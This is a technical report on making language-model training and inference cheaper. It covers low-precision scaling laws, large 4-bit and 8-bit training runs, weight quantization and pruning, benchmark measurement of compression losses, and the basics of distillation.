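L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D^β

The fit uses 465 training runs, with models of 30 to 220 million parameters and 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, and was checked on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. All these models are tiny by commercial standards. The runs simulated low precision in software, mostly with integer formats, and rounded numbers only in the forward pass.

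Other formulas fit about as well. On held-out runs, the formula based on effective parameter count explained 82 percent of the variation in loss. A version in which low precision also reduces the effective amount of data explained 84 percent, but the researchers preferred the simpler formula. They also say that the trends are their main finding and that their constants are unlikely to carry over to other architectures and datasets.

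### Trading bits for parameters

If the time an operation takes is proportional to its bits, the cost of a training run is

C = (6/16) × N × D × P

which equals the usual 6ND at 16 bits. Halving the bits therefore pays for twice as many parameters. Whether that is a good trade depends on how far the effective parameter count falls.

Hold the cost and the data fixed, so that N × P equals some constant K, and use the same precision and the same γ for all three parts. Then

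N_eff = K × (1 − exp(−P/γ))^3 / P

With the data fixed, the lowest loss comes from the largest N_eff. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

(3/γ) × exp(−P/γ) / (1 − exp(−P/γ)) = 1/P

With x = P/γ, this becomes exp(x) − 1 = 3x, which has the solution x ≈ 1.90. The best precision is therefore about 1.9γ. It does not depend on the budget or the amount of data, so under this law developers with larger budgets should add parameters and data but keep the number of bits the same.

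The published values of γ average 1.95, which would put the optimum at 3.7 bits, but Kumar and colleagues report 7 to 8 bits. The difference comes from a shift that they fit inside each exponential but omit from the printed formulas for readability. Repeating the calculation with the shifts included gives 7.0 bits.

With these constants, a model's effective parameter count is 83 percent of its actual count at 8 bits, 61 percent at 6 bits and 19 percent at 4 bits. For the same compute, an 8-bit model can have twice as many parameters as a 16-bit one, which gives it about 1.7 times as many effective parameters. A 4-bit model can have four times as many parameters but has only about 0.8 times as many effective ones. Low-precision activations cause most of the loss. At 4 bits, they multiply the effective parameter count by 0.33, compared with 0.70 for weights.

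The researchers also compared models trained with equal compute in floating-point formats from FP4 to FP32, with up to 1.6 billion parameters. Models trained at around 7 to 8 bits again performed best.

If a developer has already fixed the model's size, for instance when training a family of models for different devices, more compute can go only into more data or more bits. Adding data brings diminishing returns, so the best precision rises with the logarithm of compute. By this reasoning, small models trained on very large amounts of text need more bits than large ones.

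### Why later studies find different optima

Within a few months, better quantization methods lowered the estimated optimum to about 4 bits. *Compression Scaling Laws* (Frantar, Evci and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler law in which each form of compression multiplies the parameter count by a constant. *QuEST* (Panferov, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fits the same law to its own training method. The table compares the multipliers, and its first column is calculated from the constants and shifts of Kumar and colleagues.

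| Bits | Kumar and colleagues | Frantar and colleagues | QuEST | Frantar and colleagues, weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 1.02 | none listed |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| 2 | none | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| 1 | none | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.47 |

The studies roughly agree at 8 bits and differ by a factor of almost four at 4 bits. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in technique. Kumar and colleagues used a single scale for each tensor of activations, which makes activations especially vulnerable to outliers. QuEST applies a Hadamard transform, chooses its scales to suit the resulting bell-shaped distribution, and ignores gradients for values that rounding has distorted badly. A multiplier is therefore specific to a method and will change as methods improve. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) find in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*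 that a format's multiplier can be predicted from how accurately the format can represent random bell-curve data.

The best number of bits also depends on how much faster training gets as the bits are reduced. On chips, speed mostly doubles when the bits halve. In that case, 4-bit training gives the most effective parameters for the money in the figures of Frantar and colleagues, about 3 times as many as at 16 bits (0.75 × 4), compared with 2.3 times at 2 bits. If speed rose with the square of the reduction, as the size of a multiplier circuit suggests, 2 bits would be best.

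The same law covers sparsity. Training with half the weights at zero gives a multiplier of 0.87, almost the same as 8-bit training, for the same theoretical saving in arithmetic. At a fourfold saving, sparsity does worse, with a multiplier of 0.62 compared with 0.75 for 4-bit training. In a small test, the pattern NVIDIA's chips can exploit, two zeros in every four weights, also gave a higher loss than a looser pattern with 64 zeros in every 128.

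QuEST's optimum of 4 bits is the precision that gives the lowest loss at a given inference cost, assuming that training compute is not the limit. Panferov and colleagues trained models of up to 800 million parameters on 100 tokens per parameter and kept the backward pass in 16 bits. If only the forward pass ran four times as fast, a third of the multiplications would speed up and training would be at most 1.33 times as fast. Multiplying that by 0.70 gives 0.93, a small net loss in training, so the benefit comes later, when the 4-bit model is in use.

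*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) reaches yet another answer, because in its law the penalty for low precision grows with the data. The researchers fitted it to several hundred runs, with models of 41 to 679 million parameters and 10 to 100 billion tokens, and checked it on models of up to 70 billion parameters. It adds this term to the usual loss:

(D^β/N^α) × log2(B) / (γ × (E + 0.5)^δ × (M + 0.5)^ν)

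Here E and M are the numbers of exponent and mantissa bits, and B is the number of values that share a scale. As a developer adds parameters and data together, the ordinary terms in the law shrink but this penalty does not shrink with them, so extra bits gradually become worth using. The estimated optimum rises slowly, staying between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10^21 to 10^31 operations.

Under this law, too much data eventually makes a low-precision model worse. For a model with a billion parameters, the estimated turning point is 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and only 0.4 trillion in FP4. The FP4 figure looks too low for current methods. If α and β are about equal, the turning point grows with the square root of model size, so it would be about 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 12 billion parameters. NVIDIA trained a model of that size in NVFP4 on 10 trillion tokens,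 and its loss stayed close to that of an FP8 version throughout. NVIDIA's smaller blocks, stochastic rounding and Hadamard transforms probably account for much of the difference.

Another problem is that the researchers' optimum assumes the compute required falls in proportion to the number of bits. After testing which tensors tolerate rounding, they quantized only one input of each matrix multiplication and left the activations in the forward pass and all gradients in BF16. But Kumar and colleagues point out that current chips need both inputs in the same precision to multiply faster.

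The lowest optimum comes from *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026), which fixes the memory available for a model's weights during inference and quantizes only those weights. Its law has a single factor, so the quantity to maximize is (1 − exp(−P/γ))/P. This falls as P rises, whatever the value of γ, so under this law the best choice is always the fewest bits that still allow stable training. With three factors, as in the derivation above, the optimum is at P = 1.9γ.

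Their stronger evidence is a direct comparison of three models that each need about 8 gigabytes for their weights:

| Test | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| Tokens per second, one user | 88.8 | 79.3 | 60.7 |

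Going from 16 bits to 4 brings a large improvement, but the further step to 1 bit brings a small and mixed one. The method doesn't speed up training. If the largest model saw the same 150 billion tokens as the smallest, it took nearly eight times the training compute and saw only about 5 tokens per parameter. Low precision probably does less harm at that ratio than after the long training runs that developers now favour.

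| Study | In low precision | Held fixed | Best precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Weights, activations and attention, forward pass | Training cost | 7–8 bits |
| *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* | One input of each multiplication | Training cost | 4–8 bits, rising with compute |
| Frantar and colleagues | Weights and activations, forward pass | Cost in proportion to bits | 4 bits |
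| QuEST | Weights and activations, forward pass | Inference cost | 4 bits |
| Maskey and colleagues | Weights | Inference memory | 1 bit |

Only the first three rows are relevant to training efficiency. NVIDIA's recipe rounds the gradients, but none of these studies does. The best evidence on the effect of full 4-bit training comes from large runs.

### Large runs in 8 and 4 bits

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in training DeepSeek-V3 (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters. DeepSeek reported that in trial runs with smaller models, the loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss with BF16.

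NVIDIA drew on DeepSeek's method to train the FP8 baseline for its NVFP4 experiment. The baseline's linear layers use E4M3, except those in the first block and the last two, which stay in BF16. Each 128 × 128 square of weights shares a scale, as does each run of 128 activations or gradients. Eight-bit training can thus apply each scale to many times more values than NVFP4 does, and keep fewer layers in BF16.

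The 4-bit model in that experiment had 12 billion parameters and was trained on the same 10 trillion tokens. Its loss was less than 1 percent above the FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent above it at the end. The gap widened when NVIDIA lowered the learning rate, the size of each update, over the last fifth of training. Switching to BF16 for that final phase reduced the gap.

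The two models' benchmark scores were similar. The 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and the FP8 model scored 62.62. The 4-bit model was 2.9 points lower on coding, which NVIDIA suspects is noise, and 2.3 points higher on multilingual tests. Differences of this size in both directions could easily hide a small real decline, so the loss is the more sensitive measure.

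NVIDIA also compared its format, NVFP4, with the standard one, MXFP4, by training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in each. Compared with BF16, the final loss was about 1.5 percent higher with NVFP4 and 2.5 percent higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36 percent more tokens to match the NVFP4 model's loss. Closing a gap of a single percentage point in loss can therefore take substantially more compute.

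According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), these experiments simulated 4-bit arithmetic by rounding numbers and then multiplying them in BF16, so they tested quality but could not show a gain in speed. The later Nemotron 3 models run the multiplications in 4 bits on the chip itself. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that NVIDIA tried switching one of these models to 8 bits late in training, from 19 trillion to 20.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but scores on tasks did not, so NVIDIA used the 4-bit recipe for all of pretraining.

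NVIDIA released the much larger Nemotron 3 Ultra in June 2026. It pretrained the model in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, with 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters active at a time, which comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA believes this is the largest demonstration of stable 4-bit training so far. The run still used only about one-fifteenth of the 10^26 FLOP that the largest runs of 2025 probably passed.

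To measure how much 4-bit training reduced quality, NVIDIA took copies of the model at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens. On average, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 0.4 percent higher than that of the copies. This comparison takes less compute than a full BF16 run, but it may understate the gap because each copy trained only briefly in BF16 after trillions of tokens in 4 bits. For the first two copies, the difference was still growing slightly at the end.

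The third copy's gap shrank to 0.03 percent, but only because both versions were starting to diverge. This second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens, remains unexplained. NVIDIA got past it by returning to the 15-trillion-token checkpoint and lowering the learning rate early, and cut the planned length of training to 20 trillion tokens. The BF16 copy diverged too, so 4-bit arithmetic at that point was not the immediate cause. Earlier 4-bit training could still have caused it, because the copy inherited its weights from that training. Activations in the model's early layers had begun growing abnormally at about 7.5 trillion tokens.

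### From peak speed to net gain

NVIDIA's current chips multiply FP4 numbers four or six times as fast as BF16 numbers, depending on the chip. Leaving 16 percent of the linear layers in BF16 cuts a fourfold speedup to 1/(0.16 + 0.84/4), or 2.7x, if those layers take a proportional share of the time. Attention, communication between chips, rounding and the transforms reduce the speedup further.

The following example is illustrative. Suppose that a format is four times as fast and applies to 70 percent of a run's original time. The new time is

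0.30 + 0.70/4 = 0.475

of the old, so the run is 1/0.475, or 2.1 times, as fast. Now suppose that the effective parameter count falls to 0.7 of the actual one. The cheapest remedy is to enlarge the model by a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43, because that restores the best balance between effective parameters and data. The larger model takes 0.475 × 1.43 = 0.68 of the original time to reach the original loss. The net gain is 1/0.68, or about 1.5x, which is also 2.1 × 0.7.

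The table varies the assumptions while keeping the share at 70 percent.

| Case | Peak speed against BF16 | Speed of the run | Effective-parameter multiplier | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 2x | 1.5x | 0.86 | 1.3x |
| FP4 | 4x | 2.1x | 0.70 | 1.5x |
| FP4, faster chip | 6x | 2.4x | 0.70 | 1.7x |
| FP4, no loss of quality | 4x | 2.1x | 1.00 | 2.1x |

Moving from FP8 to FP4 on the same chip speeds up training by only about 1.1x in this example, even though the chip's peak speed doubles. No format could make the run more than 3.3 times as fast, because 30 percent of the original time would remain even if the multiplications took no time.

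NVIDIA's results suggest a range around the central figure. If closing each percentage point of the gap in loss takes 36 percent more tokens, as in the comparison with MXFP4, making up the 1.5 percent gap to BF16 would take about 1.6 times as many tokens. This would reduce a 2.1x speedup to a net 1.3x. At the same rate, Nemotron 3 Ultra's gap of roughly 0.35 percent would leave a net speedup of 1.9x. Both net speedups are probably somewhat high, since each further reduction in loss takes more data than the last.

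The 70 percent share is the least certain input, and it varies with the size of the model. In inference tests of QuEST on a consumer graphics card, individual layers of a 7-billion-parameter model ran 2.3 to 3.9 times as fast in 4-bit integers as in BF16. For an 800-million-parameter model, individual layers ran 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast, and the whole model processed its input only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. Multiplication takes up a larger share of the running time when matrices are larger, so frontier models should get closer to the peak than small test models do.

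## Quantizing and pruning trained models

The easiest and most common way to quantize a language model, according to Kumar and colleagues, is to train it in 16 bits and round its weights afterwards. This reduces the memory the model occupies and, in many settings, the time it takes to produce each token, but it saves no training compute.

### Rounding the weights

A symmetric 4-bit integer format can hold the whole numbers from −7 to 7. To store the weights 0.12, −0.31, 0.06 and 0.70, the software picks a scale of 0.1, so that the largest weight becomes 7. It divides each weight by the scale and rounds, which gives 1, −3, 1 and 7. At run time these decode to 0.1, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.7.

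If an outlier of 7.0 shares the same scale, the scale has to rise to 1, so the first three weights round to zero and 0.70 becomes 1. The remedy is a separate scale for each small group of weights, as in the block formats described earlier. A typical group has 128 weights, so a 16-bit scale for each group adds an eighth of a bit per weight.

Outliers also occur among activations, and Patel notes that in very large models they are rare but important to how the model works. LLM.int8(), an early method, keeps the few outliers in higher precision and converts everything else to 8 bits. SmoothQuant rescales the numbers so that activations have fewer extreme values, without changing the result of the multiplication.

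Better methods also account for how the model uses each weight. If a layer computes 10 × w₁ + 1 × w₂ on typical text, an error of 0.04 in w₁ changes the output by 0.4, while the same error in w₂ changes it by only 0.04. The software can measure these effects by running a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model. It then aims to preserve each layer's output rather than the weights. AWQ uses the calibration data to find the most important weights and store them more accurately. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining ones to offset the accumulated error.

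Results depend partly on the random choice of calibration text. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared GPTQ and AWQ on eight combinations of model and benchmark, using five random draws from the same body of calibration text. In five of the eight combinations, which method did better depended on the draw.

In quantization-aware training, the developer continues training with rounded weights in the forward pass, so the model adapts to the rounding. This usually preserves more quality than simple rounding but takes more compute, and developers tend to try it only after simple rounding has degraded the model too much. Rounding only the weights does not reduce the compute needed for training.

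### Removing weights

Unstructured pruning removes individual weights regardless of their position in the network. One method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Another, Wanda, multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of the input it acts on and removes the weights with the lowest products.

The removed weights become zeros scattered through a matrix, and a chip's matrix circuits normally multiply zeros like any other number. Skipping them requires a record of where they are, and looking up scattered positions interrupts the regular flow of data that makes these circuits fast. NVIDIA's chips can skip zeros in the two-in-four pattern described earlier, but that pattern restricts which weights a developer can remove.

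Recording which weights remain after pruning also takes up memory. If pruning removes half the weights and one bit per position marks whether a weight was kept, a 16-bit model needs 0.5 × 16 + 1 = 9 bits per original weight, so storage falls by a factor of 1.8 rather than 2. A 4-bit model needs 3 bits per original weight, which saves only a quarter of the storage.

Structured pruning removes whole matrix rows, attention heads or layers. This leaves an ordinary smaller network, which runs faster on any chip. But a row that contributes little overall may contain some important weights, so removing it tends to do more damage than removing the same number of individually chosen weights. Developers often retrain the smaller network to recover, which makes structured pruning similar to distillation.

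### When a smaller model runs faster

The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, or about 36 including the scaling factors stored for each group of weights. The 4-bit version fits on a single H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory, while the 16-bit version needs at least two.

To generate a token, the chip has to read every weight once. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so this takes 42 milliseconds for 140 gigabytes of 16-bit weights and 10 milliseconds for 35 gigabytes of 4-bit weights. The 140 billion operations for one token take only 0.14 milliseconds at the chip's peak 16-bit speed. Generation for a single user is therefore memory-bound, meaning that reading the weights takes nearly all the time, and 4-bit weights make generation four times as fast.

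Serving many users at once changes this, because one read of the weights can serve all of them while the arithmetic grows with each user. Quantizing only the weights does not speed up the arithmetic. The chip loads the small weights and then converts them back to higher precision before multiplying, as *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) explains. The table assumes that reading and arithmetic overlap perfectly and, for simplicity, treats the 16-bit model as if it fitted on one chip.

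| Users served together | Time per step, 16-bit weights | Time per step, 4-bit weights | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 10 ms | 4x |
| 150 | 42 ms | 21 ms | 2x |
| 300 | 42 ms | 42 ms | none |

At 300 users, generation is compute-bound. Reading a long prompt is compute-bound even for one user, because the model processes thousands of tokens in parallel. To speed up compute-bound work, the developer has to quantize the activations as well as the weights, so that the chip can use its faster 8-bit or 4-bit circuits. In long conversations, the stored keys and values for attention (the KV cache) are another bottleneck, because they grow with the text and the chip must also read them for every token.

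A claimed fourfold cut in running costs from 4-bit weights is therefore an upper limit that applies to small batches. Large providers process many users' requests together on each chip, so they are likely to gain less speed, although the memory saved lets them serve more users per chip.

### Damage that grows with training

Kumar and colleagues also measured how much damage rounding does to models trained for different lengths of time. They quantized the weights of their 16-bit models with GPTQ and fitted the increase in loss, δ, with the formula

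δ = C × (D^γ_D / N^γ_N) × exp(−P/γ)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits after rounding. The fitted exponents are 0.51 for data and 0.34 for parameters, and γ is 0.59. Doubling the training data therefore raises the damage by 42 percent, doubling the parameters lowers it by 21 percent, and removing one bit multiplies it by 5.4. The researchers treat the middle factor as roughly a power of D/N, the number of tokens per parameter. Their suggested explanation is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it.

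Longer training lowers the original model's loss but increases the damage from rounding. Setting the two rates of change equal gives the point at which they cancel:

β × B/D^β = γ_D × δ

Here B/D^β is the scaling law's term for finite data. In the fit, β and γ_D are both about 0.5, so the turning point comes when the loss added by rounding about equals the loss still due to limited data. Beyond it, more pretraining makes the quantized model worse even though the original keeps improving. This happened in the smallest model tested.

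Each additional bit multiplies the number of tokens needed to reach the turning point by 5.4. At 8 bits, that number is unrealistically large. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, Kumar and colleagues expect the effect to matter at around 5 bits and to dominate below that.

Quantization does the most damage to small models trained for a long time. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times the ratio that minimizes training compute. Under the fitted law, 100 times as much data multiplies the damage by 10, and the model would need about 1.4 more bits to offset it. The law also implies that two common ways of making inference cheaper, using smaller models and quantizing them, partly offset each other's savings. The half-size version of Chinchilla described earlier, trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, would suffer about twice as much damage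 from rounding as Chinchilla. A forecast that multiplies the full savings from both methods would be too optimistic.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) independently found a similar pattern, using more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Its exponent for training data, 0.53, is almost the same. It predicts that 4-bit rounding will raise the loss by 0.2 once a 7-billion-parameter model has been trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion. These are long extrapolations, since the law was fitted to checkpoints trained on at most 206 billion tokens.

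Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that both studies mistook the effect of the learning rate for an effect of data. Developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and models that have trained for longer are often further into that decline. To separate the two effects, the researchers followed public training runs of models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from rounding stayed roughly constant through trillions of tokens at a fixed learning rate, then jumped when the rate fell.

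They also trained a 160-million-parameter model in runs of 10 to 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run. The damage was about the same every time. A higher peak learning rate reduced it, as did averaging the weights from several points in training. They propose that a falling learning rate lets the model settle into a narrow valley of low loss, where a small shift in the weights raises the loss sharply.

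The objection does not remove the effect entirely. Kumar and colleagues still found more damage with more data when they tried a different learning-rate schedule on their smallest model, and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the damage grow slowly in a 70-million-parameter model under their own preferred schedule. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' evidence covers much larger models and longer runs, and it shows that the damage depends on choices developers can change. The exponents are therefore a poor basis for predicting that quantization will stop working at some future token count. The safer conclusion is that a heavily trained model may need more bits than an older one and that someone has to measure how many.

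### Fourteen models, three capabilities

In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (October 2026), Cheng, Wu and colleagues examined whether compression harms all abilities equally. They pruned and quantized twelve public models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters and later added two more, Qwen3 8B and 14B. For each model, they measured the loss on reference answers to 64 problems each in mathematics, programming and question answering that required combining several facts. They pruned by removing the smallest weights in the whole network, and quantized by plain rounding with one scale per row of a weight matrix and no calibration.

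The table gives the change in loss, in nats, for mathematics, code and question answering, in that order. An increase of 1 nat means the model gives each correct token, on average, 37 percent of the probability it gave before.

| Model | 30% of weights pruned | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.49 / 0.56 / −0.26 | 0.56 / 0.73 / 0.21 | 8.8 / 10.8 / 6.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.24 / 0.19 / −0.51 | 0.40 / 0.16 / −0.21 | 9.5 / 9.5 / 8.1 |
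| Qwen3 4B | 0.00 / −0.09 / −0.79 | 0.13 / 0.19 / 0.39 | 10.7 / 11.9 / 6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.03 / 0.10 / −0.41 | 0.28 / 0.48 / −0.80 | 12.9 / 13.6 / 9.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.06 / 0.03 / −0.45 | 0.09 / 0.31 / −0.23 | 9.3 / 10.8 / 6.5 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 3.49 / 4.04 / 2.54 | 1.99 / 2.35 / 0.88 | 26.2 / 27.9 / 25.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.31 / 1.23 / 0.83 | 0.95 / 0.59 / 0.88 | 15.3 / 14.1 / 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.83 / 1.47 / 0.24 | 0.72 / 0.50 / −0.27 | 21.7 / 19.2 / 15.3 |
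| Gemma 3 12B | 0.68 / 0.46 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.32 / −0.42 | 20.2 / 22.9 / 20.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.04 / 4.69 / 3.59 | 0.33 / 0.23 / −0.67 | 18.5 / 17.2 / 16.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.68 / 0.77 / 2.89 | 0.94 / 0.58 / 1.28 | 20.4 / 19.9 / 14.9 |
| Muse 30B | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.20 | 1.58 / 2.06 / −0.11 | 11.1 / 11.2 / 8.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.16 / 0.21 / −0.07 | 4.7 / 4.6 / 2.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.01 / 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.06 / 0.02 | 0.7 / 1.2 / 0.4 |

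Models degrade sharply when quantized below a certain number of bits. At 8 and 6 bits, every model stayed within 0.01 nats of the original. At 4 bits most models degraded moderately, and at 3 bits twelve of the fourteen collapsed. The threshold depends on the quantization method. In tests on smaller models, 3-bit rounding did less harm when fewer weights shared a scale.

Pruning does its damage more smoothly. For mathematics and code, Cheng and colleagues fitted the increase in loss with

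ΔL = A × (share removed / 0.3)^k

where A depends on the model. On a family of small research models called Pythia, k was 3.75 for mathematics and 3.05 for code, so doubling the share removed multiplies the loss increase by about 13 and 8. The curve has the same general shape in other models, but its constants do not carry over. Applied to another family without refitting, the Pythia constants were wrong by 0.4 to 1.9 nats. Larger models were not always sturdier, either. Gemma 3 27B lost far more from pruning than the 12B version.

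Loss on question answering followed no common curve, and in some models it fell after compression. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better answers. In four pruned versions of OLMo 3 32B whose question-answering loss had fallen, the share of exactly correct answers did not rise.

Quantization did much less harm than pruning for the same saving in storage. Going from 16 to 8 bits, which halves the storage, changed the loss by at most 0.01 nats, while removing half the weights raised the mathematics loss by between 0.09 and 17 nats. Part of this gap comes from the crude pruning method. With Wanda, a less crude method, removing half the weights raised the mathematics loss by 0.48 nats instead of 7.0 for Gemma 3 4B, and by 0.19 instead of 1.3 for Qwen3 4B. Even so, forecasters can probably treat quantization as the main source of savings from compressing trained models and pruning as a smaller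 extra.

### Reasoning models and long inputs

Reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, so small errors have more chances to accumulate. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on mathematics, science and programming. With the best methods, 8-bit weights and activations caused almost no loss, and 4-bit weights alone usually lowered scores by about a point or less. At 3 bits, the average score of the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell by 11 points with GPTQ and 17 with AWQ. Losses on competition mathematics were up to four times as large as on school arithmetic. A model trained by reinforcement learning also lost more accuracy than models that had learned to reason from another model's outputs.

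Quantization can also change how much a model writes. Liu and colleagues found no increase in length when accuracy held up, but aggressive rounding made some models write more. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) attributes this to overthinking, in which the model reaches a correct intermediate answer but does not commit to it. Discouraging 50 words and phrases typical of hesitation shortened the reasoning by 12 to 23 percent. The saving per token can therefore overstate the total saving. If a quantized model generates tokens twice as fast but writes 20 percent more of them, it finishes only about 1.7 times as fast.

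Quantization lowers scores more on long inputs. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and on long written answers. The two 8-bit methods lowered scores by less than 1 point on average. The three 4-bit methods lowered them by 1.8, 2.7 and 6.9 points, and the losses grew with input length. In retrieval tests, accuracy fell up to five times as much in other languages as in English.

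The averages conceal large differences between models. The weakest method, BNB-nf4, cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 59 points on a multilingual retrieval test, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6 points. Ordinary users face this risk because BNB-nf4 is the default 4-bit method in some popular software.

### What an unchanged score shows

Developers who claim negligible loss usually cite a benchmark average that barely changed. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that the average can stay the same while many individual answers change, because some go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. They call these changes flips.

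Singh examined 1,707 public comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The typical share of answers that changed between right and wrong was about five times the typical change in accuracy. In 145 comparisons the two models had identical scores, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Singh also audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. Nobody making these claims had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

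The best reply is that flips alone do not show a loss of ability. A model near the limit of its ability gets some questions right or wrong by a narrow margin, so any small disturbance will change some answers in each direction. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that retraining a model also changes individual answers. People do not usually conclude from this that the new version is less capable. A forecaster who wants to know how many problems a model can solve can rely on equal average scores if the test is large enough.

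This reply works for flips, but many tests are too small for it. According to Singh's formula, the number of questions needed to show that two models are equally accurate within a margin m is about

n = 6.2 × p/m²

where p is the share of questions on which exactly one of the models is right. On MMLU, p is typically 14 percent, so a margin of 2 points requires about 2,160 questions and a margin of 1 point about 8,660. Hard benchmarks tend to be much smaller. With 120 competition problems and p at 10 percent, a single run could establish equality only to within about 7 points.

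The reply also depends on the test covering the abilities that matter, but results for long inputs, other languages and hard mathematics show that the losses are often in abilities the test leaves out. An unchanged average on a short, easy English benchmark is good evidence that 8-bit quantization is harmless, because broader tests mostly show the same result. It is much weaker evidence for 4-bit quantization, and at 3 bits even the average usually falls.

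### Bits per weight over time

A natural measure of how quickly compression is improving is the fewest bits per weight at which a model keeps a fixed quality, tracked by year. For the years to be comparable, the series would have to count the bits used by scales and position records, use the same limit on quality loss throughout, and include hard tasks and long inputs in the quality tests. It would also have to separate plain rounding from methods that retrain the model, since retraining takes additional compute.

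No study discussed here provides such a series, and the available results give only a rough outline. LLM.int8() made 8-bit weights practical for large language models in 2022, and GPTQ and AWQ did the same for 4-bit weights by 2023. In 2025, Liu and colleagues still found 4 bits nearly harmless and 3 bits risky. These results suggest that the minimum bit width halved within about a year and then stayed near 4 bits for at least two years, but they come from different models and tests.

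Compression methods may have made some progress despite the plateau, because models have become harder to compress. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* reports that the training data for leading models of around 7 billion parameters grew nearly 50-fold in four years. Under the damage law of Kumar and colleagues, that growth alone would raise the number of bits needed for the same damage by about 1.2. If the law held, methods that stayed at 4 bits over that period would have improved by about 1.2 bits. The improvement would be smaller if Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues are right about the learning rate.

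Researchers could settle this by applying each year's methods to one fixed set of models, and one fixed method to each year's models. Most of the materials are public, including the 1,500 quantized checkpoints and the training histories of several open models. Until someone runs these tests, forecasters have no measured annual rate of improvement in bits per weight to extrapolate.

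## Distillation and the falling cost of a fixed capability

Distillation trains a student model on another model's outputs, so the student can have far fewer parameters and a different design, whereas quantization and pruning alter the weights of a finished model. Researchers rarely track distillation's effect over time separately from the broader trends that include it, such as the falling price of a given benchmark score. Estimates of those trends range from about 3x to 60x a year.

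### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pretraining, the only right answer is the token that came next in the text. Distillation replaces that answer with the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful" with the last word missing. The teacher, an early Google language model called BERT, gave high probabilities to "day" and "life" and smaller ones to words such as "future", "story" and "world".

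The loss at one position is

loss = −Σ t × log(s)

where t is the teacher's probability for a token, s is the student's, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "day", "life" and "story" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A student that gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 has a loss of 1.30. A student that matches the teacher exactly has the lowest possible loss, 0.90.

Developers can also use a higher "temperature" T, raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 2 turns 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 into 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, so the student learns more from the unlikely tokens. Many recipes combine this loss with the ordinary one.

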